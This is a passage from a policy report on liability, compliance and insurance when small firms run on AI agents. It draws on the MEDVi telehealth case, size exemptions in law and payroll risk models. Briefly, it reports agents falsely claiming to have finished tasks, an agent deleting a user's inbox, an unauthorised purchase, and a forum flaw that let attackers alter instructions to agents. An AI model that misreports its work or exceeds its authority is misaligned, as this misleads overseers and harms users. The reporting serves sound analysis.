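According to Day's complaint, MEDVi was one of dozens of nearly identical websites selling the tablets. The complaint lists 12 of them, each with its own online waiting room at OpenLoop, and several with terms of use that name Triad Rx as a partner pharmacy. Day's lawyers describe OpenLoop as the hub of a single scheme and allege that it also controls Triad Rx. They cite company filings for a related pharmacy business that list OpenLoop's chief executive as an officer or agent. If they are right, customers who thought they were comparing rival sellers were looking at one operation.

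The FDA wrote separately to at least four of these storefronts. Intimate Rose and Lovely Meds received letters in September 2025, and Moon, Alkire and Close's list of recipients from February 2026 includes MEDVi and 24HrDoc. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports that the agency sent 25 more letters to telehealth companies in June. That brought the total for the first half of the year to 55. In November, Pifer Parduhn's *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* (2026) still described an FDA crackdown.

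OpenLoop's chief executive says it supports more than 170 organisations, so one case against it could affect far more sellers than one letter to a storefront. But the FDA's letters concern claims made on the websites, and supplying a website with doctors is different from writing its advertisements. Losing OpenLoop also might not have closed MEDVi for long, because MEDVi already used CareValidate as well.

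Depending on a shared supplier also carries risks. In January 2026 a hacker broke into OpenLoop's systems and claimed to have taken the records of about 1.6 million patients. The company confirmed that at least 68,160 people were affected in Texas alone, and it now faces several class actions. These patients at least have an identifiable company to sue, though many may never have heard of OpenLoop.

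None of the actions in the table targets a company that supplied MEDVi's AI tools. Some of the suspicious doctor profiles that Business Insider found carried watermarks from Google's Gemini, which helped show that the pictures were artificial but not who had made them. Responsibility in this case has moved towards a few other companies, namely a medical supplier, a pharmacy and an advertising platform.

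### Whether a bigger company would have been safer

Hims & Hers sells many of the same kinds of drugs as MEDVi to far more people. On 29 July 2026 the FTC, California and Utah sued it, and five more states joined on 10 November. *Hims & Hers faces seven states* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 68-page complaint with 16 counts. The complaint alleges that the company advertised free consultations while signing people up for paid prescriptions, made cancellation difficult, and shared health information with advertising platforms after promising privacy. It alleges that the company uploaded about 14 million customer email addresses to Meta. By comparison, MEDVi reported 250,000 customers in total at the end of 2025. Hims & Hers denies the claims, and the court has not ruled on any of them.

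If the allegations are true, Hims & Hers' size did not protect those customers. BioSpace's *Hims & Hers’ Woes Compound as FDA Hits Company With Warning Letter* also reports that an FDA inspector found rodents, birds and insects at a compounding pharmacy the company owns. But as the owner, Hims & Hers has to answer for that pharmacy, whereas MEDVi's pharmacies belong to other companies.

Larger companies seem to attract regulators' attention faster. Hims & Hers launched a compounded semaglutide pill on 5 February 2026. According to Mondaq's *FDA Tightens the Belt on GLP-1 Compounding*, the FDA announced less than 24 hours later that it intended to act, and the company withdrew the pill on 7 February. MEDVi received its warning letter nine months after Futurism exposed the altered photographs. The comparison is uneven because the Hims & Hers pill directly challenged Novo Nordisk, the maker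 of Wegovy, which had lawyers ready and immediately promised legal action.

The FTC also pursues less prominent sellers. In a case against the telehealth company NextMed, it charged a founder and the chief executive by name. The allegations resembled those against MEDVi and included fake testimonials and before-and-after photographs of people who had never used the drugs, according to Kelley Drye's *The FTC Takes a ShOt at Telehealth Program for Allegedly Deceptive Pricing*. NextMed's operators settled for $150,000, according to MyChesCo's *Telehealth Weight-Loss Provider NextMed Hit With FTC Crackdown*. Regulators can therefore reach individuals behind such companies, but MEDVi's 2025 sales were 2,673 times the size of that settlement.

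These cases fit the view that large companies are easier to notice and more worth suing, and give little support to the idea that they behave better. But three companies are too few to settle the question, and the Hims & Hers suit is about billing and privacy, not invented doctors.

### How much of this was the work of AI

People directed most of the conduct in the MEDVi case. Gallagher chose the business model, someone decided to put new faces on old photographs, and marketers placed the advertisements. The customer service AI may have acted with little supervision, but the main allegations do not depend on anything it did. The case is therefore evidence about what two people can do with cheap automation and the help of suppliers, and much weaker evidence about agents that act on their own.

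MEDVi said in April that it had only recently become aware of advertisements with possibly AI-generated doctors. That defence would be more plausible if affiliates used autonomous agents to invent the doctors and place the ads. On Thompson's view, though, ignorance would be a weak excuse, because MEDVi's own website carried a notice that people in its advertisements "may be actors or AI portraying doctors".

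## Compliance departments and laws that exempt small firms

MEDVi paid suppliers to handle its compliance. Lenders, insurers and drug makers more often have their own compliance departments, and the biggest banks employ thousands of people in theirs. If three people with AI agents can do work that once took 60, their firm may have no compliance department and may be too small for some laws to apply.

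### What the department does

Suppose a consumer lender in Colorado has 60 employees, three of them in compliance, and handles 20,000 loan applications a year. US credit rules generally give it 30 days to tell a refused applicant the specific reasons. The compliance staff turn that rule into a procedure, with a letter template, a list of acceptable reasons and a deadline that appears on the loan officer's screen.

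Then they check whether staff follow the procedure. Each month they pull 100 refusals, compare the letters with the files, and look for officers who refuse women more often than their colleagues do. They also take complaints from inside the firm, such as a clerk's report that a manager is backdating letters. They keep each application for the 25 months that the credit rules require, report problems to the board, and answer the regulator's questions.

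Much of this work helps with explanation and stopping, two of the five parts of accountability. The regulator gets records made at the time, and the backdating may end before any applicant complains.

### Why firms pay for one

The law gives companies a reason to police themselves, but ordinary liability can discourage them from doing so. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) distinguishes preventive measures from policing measures. Preventive measures, such as a limit on the loans one officer can approve, make misconduct harder or less profitable. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, make it more likely that the authorities will punish the wrongdoer. They also expose the firm to punishment, because it is liable for what its employees did.

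Say the lender's officers would commit ten frauds a year, each causing $100,000 of harm, and the authorities would detect one in ten. A fine of $1 million per detected fraud then makes the lender's expected fines equal to the total harm. Monitoring would halve the number of frauds but raise the detection rate to 40%.

| | Frauds | Harm | Fine per detected fraud | Expected fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
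| No monitoring | 10 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Monitoring, same fine | 5 | $500,000 | $1 million | $2 million |
| Monitoring, reduced fine | 5 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $500,000 |

With a fixed fine, the lender pays twice as much if it prevents half the harm. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favour high fines with a large reduction for firms that monitor, investigate and report. The reduced fine should still equal the harm divided by the chance of detection, so that the firm pays for the harm that remains. US sentencing guidelines have reduced fines for firms with compliance programmes since 1991, but Arlen and Kraakman thought the reduction gave firms too little reason to monitor and report.

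Their argument assumes that the firm and the wrongdoer are different people. In a three-person company, the owners would be monitoring themselves and then deciding whether to report themselves, and a discount on the fine is a weak reason to do that. Small companies are not beyond prosecutors' reach, though. Arlen and Kraakman cite a finding that more than 95% of the firms convicted in US federal courts between 1984 and 1988 were closely held, meaning that a few people owned them. (Most companies are closely held, and some of those are large.)

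Replacing employees with agents also changes which compliance measures work. Policing deters employees because they fear punishment, but an agent has no job or savings to lose. Prevention may get easier, because a lender can build a loan limit into an agent's permissions, whereas a loan officer might ignore a limit set in a memo.

Since the 1996 *Caremark* decision, Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, has required directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings violations to the board's attention. If directors don't, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf. *Havens for Corporate Lawbreaking* (2026) argues that companies can escape this pressure by reincorporating elsewhere, as Twitter did when it moved from Delaware to Nevada in 2023. A founder who is the only director and shareholder doesn't need to move, because nobody else has the right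 to bring the suit.

### Whether these departments prevent violations

It is hard to test whether compliance departments work, because a firm that starts looking for violations will find more of them. Its recorded violations can rise while actual misconduct falls.

A firm can show the outward signs of compliance without the substance. According to *Organizational Misconduct*, US courts and agencies judge a firm's care by whether it had internal structures "ostensibly designed to detect and discourage" wrongdoing. A manual and an annual training video might meet that standard even if they change nobody's behavior.

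Large firms do not clearly have better safety or compliance records than small ones. The Los Angeles Times' *Tailored regulation may not spell relief* (2007) reports that RAND researchers found fewer deaths at small businesses' workplaces than at workplaces of the same size owned by medium-sized companies, which presumably had more safety staff. Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* (2004) cites one study in which small firms may have complied less often and another that suggests the opposite. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of a compliance department, but they do suggest that a firm's lack of one is poor evidence that it breaks the law more often.

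### How laws count size

Bruce (2022) writes in *An Economic Analysis of Business Exemptions from Public Policies* that virtually every US regulation exempts businesses that are small enough by some measure. The measure varies widely.

| Law | Test of size | Treatment of those below it |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, on employment discrimination | 15 employees | The law does not apply |
| Family and Medical Leave Act | 50 employees | Private employers need not offer the leave |
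| Federal workplace safety inspections | More than 10 employees, in lower-risk industries | No routine inspections, but inspectors can respond to complaints and deaths |
| California's SB 53, on the most powerful AI models | $500 million in annual revenue | Fewer duties |
| Colorado's SB 26-189, on automated decisions | None | Every deployer has the same duties |
| EU AI Act | 250 staff, plus a test of turnover or assets | Simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines |

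SB 53 covers only companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, and those above its revenue threshold have the most duties. A small firm that rents such a model has no duties under the law.

Colorado has moved away from exempting small firms. Its 2024 AI Act exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from duties such as assessing their systems' impact. The replacement that the governor signed in May 2026 has no such exemption, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines a deployer as anyone doing business in the state who uses the technology to influence important decisions, including those about jobs, loans and housing. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced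 by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It also places fewer duties on firms of all sizes, dropping the impact assessments and mainly requiring notices, records and a right to human review.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce those duties. The legislature gave that office $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would require 0.4 of an additional employee. Covering every small deployer will change little if hardly anyone checks whether they comply.

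The EU takes a middle course by giving small firms concessions under the AI Act, including simpler technical documents and lower caps on fines. For many breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms it is whichever is lower, so a firm with €1 million in turnover would owe at most €30,000. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, extended small firms' concessions to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and also postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains.

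The EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm has a gap that suits companies run by agents. A firm with fewer than 250 staff qualifies if either its turnover is at most €50 million or its balance sheet is at most €43 million. A two-person European company with MEDVi's sales could therefore qualify if it outsourced nearly everything and owned little.

### A lender that goes from 60 people to three

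Now suppose the Colorado lender hands its work to agents and keeps only three people, while still handling 20,000 applications a year.

When the lender's headcount falls below 50, it no longer has to offer family leave. Below 20, the federal ban on age discrimination in employment stops applying, and below 15, so do Title VII and the employment provisions of federal disability law. These laws protect the lender's own workers and job applicants, and it now has very few of either, so few people lose protection.

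Federal law still forbids the lender to discriminate in lending and requires it to give reasons when it refuses a loan, however few people it employs. Some of these rules are looser for lenders that receive few applications. For example, a lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give its reasons orally, but this lender is far above that limit.

Colorado's new law will add more duties. The lender must tell applicants that it uses automated technology in its decisions, explain the technology's role to those it refuses, and keep records for three years. Applicants who are refused can ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to overrule the system and does not simply accept its output. If the lender refuses 12,000 people a year and a fifth of them ask for a review, it will have 2,400 reviews to do. At half an hour each, they would take one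 of the three owners about two-thirds of a working year.

But the lender owes a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A three-person lender could argue that 2,400 reviews are unreasonable for a firm its size, an argument that would be harder for a lender with 60 employees to make. The phrase could therefore work as an exemption for small firms, even though the law has no size threshold.

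In this example, the firm becomes exempt from much less of the law than its smaller headcount suggests. The larger practical loss is the 57 people who might have noticed something wrong, including the clerk who would have reported the backdated letters. An agent may not treat a wrong date as something to report.

The gap is more serious in hiring. A company with 14 employees can use an agent to screen 10,000 applicants for one job, and none of them can sue it under Title VII, which covers only employers with at least 15 employees. That threshold ignores the number of applicants, even though most of the people the agent could harm are applicants the company rejects. They may have other claims, since an older federal civil rights law covers race discrimination by employers of any size, and Colorado's anti-discrimination law has no minimum number of employees.

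### When headcount stops measuring harm

Bradford's explanation of why exemptions exist shows what has gone wrong in the hiring case. Complying with a rule has a fixed cost, such as learning what it requires, and a cost that grows with the amount of business. The rule's benefits usually grow with the amount of business too. Below some size, the rule therefore costs more than it is worth. If both relationships are straight lines, a firm should be exempt when

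size < fixed cost ÷ (benefit per unit − variable cost per unit).

Suppose a lending rule costs each lender $20,000 a year plus $1 per application, and prevents $5 of harm per application. The net benefit is $4 per application, so it takes 5,000 applications a year to cover the $20,000, and lenders with fewer than that should be exempt.

Bradford discusses an objection from Richard Pierce, who argued that small businesses cause more than their share of the harm that regulation is meant to prevent. Bradford replies that this changes where the size cutoff for an exemption should be, but that for some very small firms the fixed cost of complying would still exceed any benefit from regulating them. He does not think an exemption is justified just because a rule would put small firms out of business. In his view, if a rule prevents more harm than it costs, including the cost of closing the firm,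 the firm should close. He also concedes that exemptions have their own costs, which make the case for them less clear in practice.

Bradford thinks a firm's size should be measured by whatever increases the rule's value, such as the amount of pollution for a pollution law. If that is hard to measure, regulators can use a substitute that rises and falls with it. Headcount used to be a fair substitute in lending. When 60 people handled 20,000 applications, each handled about 333, so an exemption for firms with fewer than 15 employees covered lenders with up to about 5,000 applications, which is where the line should be. With agents, three people handle 20,000 applications and a firm of 14 could handle about 93,000, so the same exemption now covers lenders nearly 19 times as large as it should.

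Exemptions can also attract the activity that a law is meant to control. Bradford cites research by Randy Becker and Vernon Henderson, who found that US air quality rules encouraged the growth of small, relatively dirty plants that the rules did not cover.

### French firms with 49 employees

The best-known evidence of how firms respond to a size threshold comes from France. At 50 employees, a French company must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, LeLarge and Van Reenen (2013) counted 416 French manufacturers with 49 employees and only 160 with 50. Their revised paper (2016) estimates that the duties act like a 2.3% tax on labour and cost France 3.4% of GDP. Much of that loss arises because French wages are slow to fall, and with fully flexible wages it would be 1.3%.

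But many of those firms may not have had 49 employees. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, point out that the figures came from tax returns, where employers state their own headcount. When they counted employees from payroll records instead, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms reporting too few employees rose from about 50% to about 70% around the threshold. Tax inspectors had little reason to check the headcount, because it did not affect the tax bill, but trade unions and employees often had no other public figure to go by. The share of firms with works councils jumped from about 25% to 60% once declared headcount passed 49, so firms appear to have avoided the duty by misreporting their size.

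Many firms neither obeyed the rules nor stayed small, which weakens the estimate of what the rules cost France. French employers who wanted to avoid the duties had to give up growth or misstate how many people they employed. An employer that uses agents can avoid the duties without doing either, because its business can keep growing with 49 employees, or even with three.

### Agents as compliance staff

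Agents could also do the compliance work. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier, argues that AI will make some compliance tasks much cheaper, which would reduce large firms' advantage over startups. It proposes "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI can largely automate compliance with it. The title of Ohm's *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025) suggests he thinks compliance costs could fall close to zero.

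*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites an estimate that compliance with the EU AI Act alone could make up as much as 17% of the total expense of an AI system. Small firms have long reduced such costs by buying standard products. Bradford's example is the ready-made pension plan, whose seller spreads the cost of designing it over many customers. A company that rents out a compliance agent would spread its development costs in the same way.

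An agent could also be more thorough. The lender's old department checked 1,200 of its 12,000 refusals a year, while an agent could check them all and log each comparison. If such agents are reliable, they weaken the case for exempting small firms, because that case rests on the fixed cost of compliance. If the lending rule's fixed cost fell from $20,000 to $4,000, the exemption should end at 1,000 applications instead of 5,000.

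Their reliability is much less clear. In *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, the Institute for Law & AI says that compliance professionals already report significant benefits, but that some costs may be hard to reduce through automation. Neither point shows how often an agent misses a violation. A small experiment in AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* gives some reason for caution. Three chatbots were asked to act as compliance officers and estimate the first-year work under California's rules on automated decisions. ChatGPT's answers ranged from 80 to 300 hours, while Claude's and Grok's ranged from 450 to 730. The official estimate was 360. Estimating hours is different from doing the work, but the answers evidently rested on very different assumptions about what the work involved.

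Fuller records are useful only if they are accurate. In *Agents of Chaos*, the study with the deleted mail server, agents sometimes reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. A log that the surrounding software records automatically is better evidence than an agent's own account.

Someone also has to check the compliance agent. In the three-person lender, that job falls to the owners, who profit from approving loans quickly and can switch the agent off. If the compliance agent runs on the same model as the lending agent, it may make the same mistakes. An outside auditor would be more independent, but hiring one brings back a fixed cost.

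Regulators could test the lender directly instead of relying on its logs. For instance, they could submit pairs of made-up applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the answers. Agents would make it cheap to submit thousands of these, which might help an office with 0.4 of an employee more than having more records would.

### Counting something other than employees

Lawmakers could replace headcount with the number of decisions a firm makes or the number of people it affects. California's privacy law already takes a similar approach, covering businesses that buy, sell or share the personal information of 100,000 or more consumers or households a year, even if they have few employees and little revenue. On either measure, the three-person lender would have the same duties as when it employed 60.

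The French case suggests basing exemptions on a number that someone other than the firm already records. Payroll data were hard to falsify because they determined social security contributions and errors could bring heavy fines. For loans or sales, payment records might serve the same purpose. Firms could more easily misstate how many people their agent had turned down, because a refusal creates no payment record.

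Computing power is easier to measure but gives a regulator less information about small deployers. The amount used to train a model, the measure used in SB 53, roughly indicates what the model can do, but it is the same for every customer who rents the model. A model provider could instead measure how much computing each customer uses, since it already bills for that. But a fraudulent email takes no more computing than an honest one, and any fixed limit would soon be out of date as models became more efficient.

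Counting decisions fits lending and hiring best, because the possible harm grows with the number of people the firm judges. Even there, the law would have to add together the decisions of all the companies one person controls. Otherwise the owner of a lender with 20,000 applications could split it into 50 companies with 400 each.

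## Small firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Splitting a lender into 50 companies also limits what its victims can collect, because victims who win damages against one of the companies can normally collect only from what that company owns. A company is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay the damages a court would order. Its victims go partly unpaid, and it has less reason to prevent harm.

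### Why a firm with little to lose takes less care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, models someone who can make an accident less likely by taking care. Let H be the harm an accident would cause, x the cost of care, and p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × H.

Someone with assets A can't lose more than A. If they must pay for any harm they cause, careless or not (strict liability), they will instead minimise

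x + p(x) × min(A, H),

where min(A, H) is the smaller of the two amounts. Anyone who owns at least H chooses the right level of care. Below that, care falls as assets fall, and someone who owns very little takes no care at all.

Suppose a company of three people uses AI agents to run payroll for 400 employers. Each year there is a 2% chance that an agent sends a month's wages to the wrong accounts, causing $10 million of harm. The company has $200,000 in assets. It could cut the risk to 0.5% by paying someone $50,000 a year to approve every change of bank details.

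| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the precaution | $0 | $50,000 |
| Expected harm | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| Total cost to society | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Damages the company expects to pay | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Total cost to the company | $4,000 | $51,000 |

The precaution prevents $150,000 of expected harm but saves the company only $3,000, so a company that cares only about money skips it. The company would need about $3.3 million in assets for the precaution to pay for itself. A firm with $25 million, like the marketing firm in the earlier example, would take the precaution, but none of the 500 firms with $50,000 each would.

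The result is a little better if the company owes damages only when it was careless. The precaution then removes all of its liability, which saves it $4,000 instead of $3,000, and the assets it needs fall to $2.5 million. Shavell shows that this is true in general, because a careful firm owes nothing under a negligence rule.

Some companies also operate when they should not operate at all. If the payroll company earns $60,000 a year before these costs, society would be better off without it, because care and expected harm total $100,000 even with the precaution. The owners expect to pay only $4,000, so they stay in business.

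Owners have more to lose than the company's current assets. If bankruptcy would also cost them future profits worth $1 million, they have $1.2 million at stake, but the precaution still saves them only $18,000. Cheap agents may reduce that stake, because people who can set up another payroll company in a week lose less when the first one fails.

### When the owner has to pay

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose what they invested but normally do not have to pay the company's debts. It costs little to obtain. Shavell noted that US states typically require no minimum capital to form a company, and that Kentucky had dropped its $1,000 requirement.

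Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", making a shareholder pay for the company's wrongs. US courts do this mainly when an owner has mixed the company's money with their own, ignored its separate existence or used it to commit fraud. Having too little capital in the company counts against the owner but is often not enough. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a taxi owner had split his fleet among ten companies, most or all of which had two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. New York's highest court held that this split did not by itself make him personally liable to a pedestrian hit by one of the cabs. Someone who runs 50 online shops through 50 companies could make the same argument.

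Limited liability does not protect people from being sued for their own wrongs. If one of the payroll company's owners carelessly types in the wrong account numbers, the victims can sue that owner personally. Sole operators do nearly all the work themselves, so forming a company protects them less than it might seem.

Agents could increase that protection. When an agent enters the wrong numbers, a victim who wants to hold the owner liable may have to show that the owner was careless in setting up or supervising the agent. Creating a separate company to own the agent would put another legal barrier between the victim and the owner. Even if the victim wins against the owner, the owner may have little more money than the company.

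### Moving dangerous work to small companies

If small companies can escape liability, large ones have a reason to pass dangerous work to them. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied hazards that cause disease long after exposure. When the disease appears, the damages are large, and the company has had years to arrange its affairs to avoid paying them. One way is to move the hazardous tasks into a separate company with few assets.

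Their regressions covered the entry of small firms into the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability for such hazards grew. In a book chapter of the same name, Ringleb and Wiggins link the change in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors. They conclude that this kind of divestiture may be a significant problem.

Later researchers have questioned how much such comparisons can show. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, points out that industries, and firms of different sizes, also differ in other ways, such as experience and skill. Small firms might therefore have multiplied in dangerous industries for reasons unrelated to liability.

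*Accidents Waiting to Happen*, by Anna Alberini and David Austin, compares US states that adopted strict liability for pollution at different times. Toxic releases became less frequent and less severe after adoption, except, according to Boomhower's summary, at the smallest firms. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. This supports Shavell's prediction about care more than it supports the idea that liability creates more small firms.

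### Oil producers in Texas

A 2001 Texas law allowed a better test by requiring every oil and gas producer to post a bond. Wells left unplugged after production ends can leak into groundwater, and a bankrupt producer will not plug them. Nearly all producers bought their bond from an insurer, which promised to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the producer left its wells unplugged. The insurer could then demand the money back from the producer.

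A bond covering up to ten wells had a face value of $25,000. The annual premium was typically 1% to 2.5% of that ($250 to $625), but could exceed 15% ($3,750) for a producer with weak finances or a poor safety record. Before the law, most producers had avoided bonds by paying a $100 fee, an option open to those with a clean record.

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the staggered introduction of Texas's bond requirement to measure its effects. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, in a month set by the regulator. For a year, therefore, Texas had producers with and without bonds that were otherwise much alike.

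According to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, 28.3% of the smallest fifth of established producers left the industry in the year the rule took effect, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the share was about 7% in both years. The 2015 version of the study found that the departing firms had broken environmental rules 42% more often per well than those that stayed. Most production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, so the bonds reduced the number of small producers Texas had to watch.

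Environmental damage also fell. The number of wells abandoned by departing producers fell from about 16 a month to about three. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) notes that the fall in violations came from small drillers, while violations by large drillers hardly changed.

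The evidence on damage is weaker than the evidence on departures because it mostly compares Texas before and after the law, and something else could have made drilling safer in the same years. Boomhower checked the other rules Texas introduced at the time and found them mainly procedural. He estimated a smaller fall in blowouts, of 51%, when he used Louisiana as a comparison.

Most of the improvement under the bonds seems to have come from firms that stayed in business rather than from the removal of bad firms, which fits Shavell's view that the threat of losing money changes behaviour. In the 2015 version, violations per well fell by 19% overall and by 16% among firms that stayed, though these estimates are imprecise. Blowouts fell by 67% and 62% respectively.

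Bonds have not solved the problem for the industry as a whole. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that in 11 of 13 states the required bonds were too small to cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells change hands especially often and tend to go to low-revenue firms. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary of their study, reports that idle wells that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later.

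This looks like the behaviour Ringleb and Wiggins described, though sellers may also have an innocent reason. Small firms can have lower operating costs, and the wells they buy are more likely to keep producing. But plugging a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, and a $25,000 bond spread over ten wells provides $2,500 for each.

Texas also knew where the wells were and could refuse to renew a producer's licence. Regulators of AI agents mostly lack these advantages. The furniture sellers don't need permission to use an agent, so regulators would have to find them before enforcing a law that required them to post a bond.

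### Insurance that rewards care

The payroll company will not buy full insurance voluntarily. Insuring against a 2% annual risk of causing $10 million in harm costs $200,000 a year, even if the insurer adds nothing for its expenses. Since the company can pay at most $200,000 in damages, 98% of that premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

If the law requires full cover, the outcome depends on whether the insurer can tell if someone is approving the changes to bank details.

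| Company's total expected cost | Skips the precaution | Takes the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $4,000 | $51,000 |
| Full cover, insurer can check | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Full cover, insurer cannot check | $200,000 | $250,000 |

An insurer that can check whether the company takes the precaution charges $200,000 without it and $50,000 with it. The company then saves $150,000 on its premium by spending $50,000 on the precaution, so it makes the choice that is best for society. If its business brings in less than $100,000 a year, the combined cost of the precaution and the premium, it closes, which is also best for society.

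An insurer that cannot verify whether companies took the precaution has to charge them all the same premium. It will expect them to skip the precaution and charge $200,000, so a company that took it anyway would bear the expense without getting a lower premium. Insurance can even make companies less careful in this case. An uninsured company would buy a $2,000 software check that lowered the risk by just as much, because the check would reduce the damages it expects to pay by $3,000, but a fully insured company would not buy it if its premium stayed the same.

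The amount of cover also matters. With a $1 million limit, an insurer that checks for the $50,000 precaution would reduce the premium by only $15,000 for a company that took it. The precaution would be worth its cost to the company only if the limit were at least about $3.2 million.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that compulsory cover can exclude people who can't afford the premium in advance, even if their activity does more good than harm. The best requirement may therefore be lower than the full possible harm.

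### Minimum capital and solvent suppliers

A law could instead require payroll companies to hold a minimum amount of capital. With $3.4 million at stake, any company in the business would pay for the precaution. But the rule would also shut out a three-person company that earns $150,000 a year before these costs. With compulsory insurance and an insurer that checks for the precaution, that company would pay a total of $100,000 for its premium and the precaution, stay open, and leave society $50,000 better off.

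Shavell (2005) finds that the best insurance requirement does better than the best capital requirement when insurers can observe how much care a firm takes. When they cannot, a capital requirement may be better because it puts the owners' own money at risk. A bond requirement falls between the two, because a producer that deposits cash puts its own capital at risk, while one that buys a bond deals with an insurer that can charge risky firms more and pursue them for repayment.

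Another remedy is to make a richer party liable too, as several bills would do with model providers. If the payroll company's provider had to pay whatever its customer could not, it would expect to lose $196,000 a year on a customer that skipped the precaution. It could then require the precaution or charge more. Shavell (1986) notes that this reduces risk only to the extent that the richer party has assets at stake and can control the other's behavior. A provider that cannot see whether anyone approves the changes is in the same position as an insurer that cannot check.

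The state could also order payroll companies to take the precaution. That would address the lack of care, but it would not close companies whose remaining risk outweighs their value. The threat of prison can deter people who have no money to lose, though prisons are expensive and the state would have to prove a crime.

None of this helps a victim whose losses are still unpaid. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses no-fault compensation schemes, which would pay people harmed by AI agents without first deciding who was to blame. Some US states already have public funds for people injured by drivers who cannot pay. A similar fund would compensate the payroll company's victims, but it would not make the company more careful unless riskier companies had to contribute more.

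### The market for AI insurance in 2026

Small firms' existing insurance may not cover harm caused by their agents. General liability insurance, the standard business policy, covers claims for bodily injury and property damage, and some claims about advertising. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced clauses that insurers can add to a policy to exclude such claims when they arise from generative AI.

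Most of the harm that office agents could do falls under other policies. In Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, an actuary sorts some hypothetical accidents by type of insurance. If an agent leaks its login details, that falls under cyber insurance. If it misreads an inbox and sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person, that falls under professional liability insurance, which covers costly mistakes in a firm's work. If it tells another agent about its owner's clients, that could fall under both. A small firm with only one of these policies might discover the gap after the accident.

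Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Armilla began offering a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays for certain losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the tool before insuring it, which brings it closer to the insurer that can check. But an assessment of the model alone would miss the payroll company's problem, which is that nobody approves the changes.

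Li thinks the pricing of agents' risks is unsettled because an agent may do the same task differently each time, and its records often lack the detail to show what it did and why. He gives the example of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. Reconstructing what happened was not straightforward, even though Yue was an expert.

A fair premium for the payroll company would be about $5,000 a year for each $1 million of cover with the precaution and $20,000 without it, plus the insurer's expenses. To charge those prices, an insurer has to know that the risks are 0.5% and 2%, and it would need many customers to find out. If it insured 100 such companies for a year, the chance of no accidents would be 61% if they all took the precaution and 13% if none did. A year without claims would therefore leave the insurer unsure which kind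 of customer it had.

With 1,000 companies the difference would be much clearer, because the insurer would expect five accidents in one case and 20 in the other. By then, though, the customers might be using a new model, and last year's claims could be a poor guide to it. Publicised incidents help little in estimating large losses. In one that Haykel describes, an agent bought eggs without authorisation, but they cost only $31.43.

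Insurers also depend on accidents not all happening at once. Li describes a security hole in Moltbook, a forum where AI agents exchange messages. Anyone with an exposed key could change the posts the agents were reading, so an attacker could have altered the instructions reaching thousands of agents. A fault in a widely used model could spread in a similar way.

If an insurer covers 500 careful payroll companies and their accidents are independent, it can expect two or three accidents a year, costing about $25 million in total, which premiums would cover. If all 500 use the same model and a single fault makes them fail together, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer owes nothing in most years and $5 billion in the year the fault occurs. Unless it has that much in reserve or has bought cover from other insurers, it will, like the firms, be unable to pay.

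## Whom the law holds liable when an agent does harm

Liability insurance pays only when the law holds the insured company liable. A victim can sue under several areas of law, which differ in who can be held liable and what the victim has to prove.

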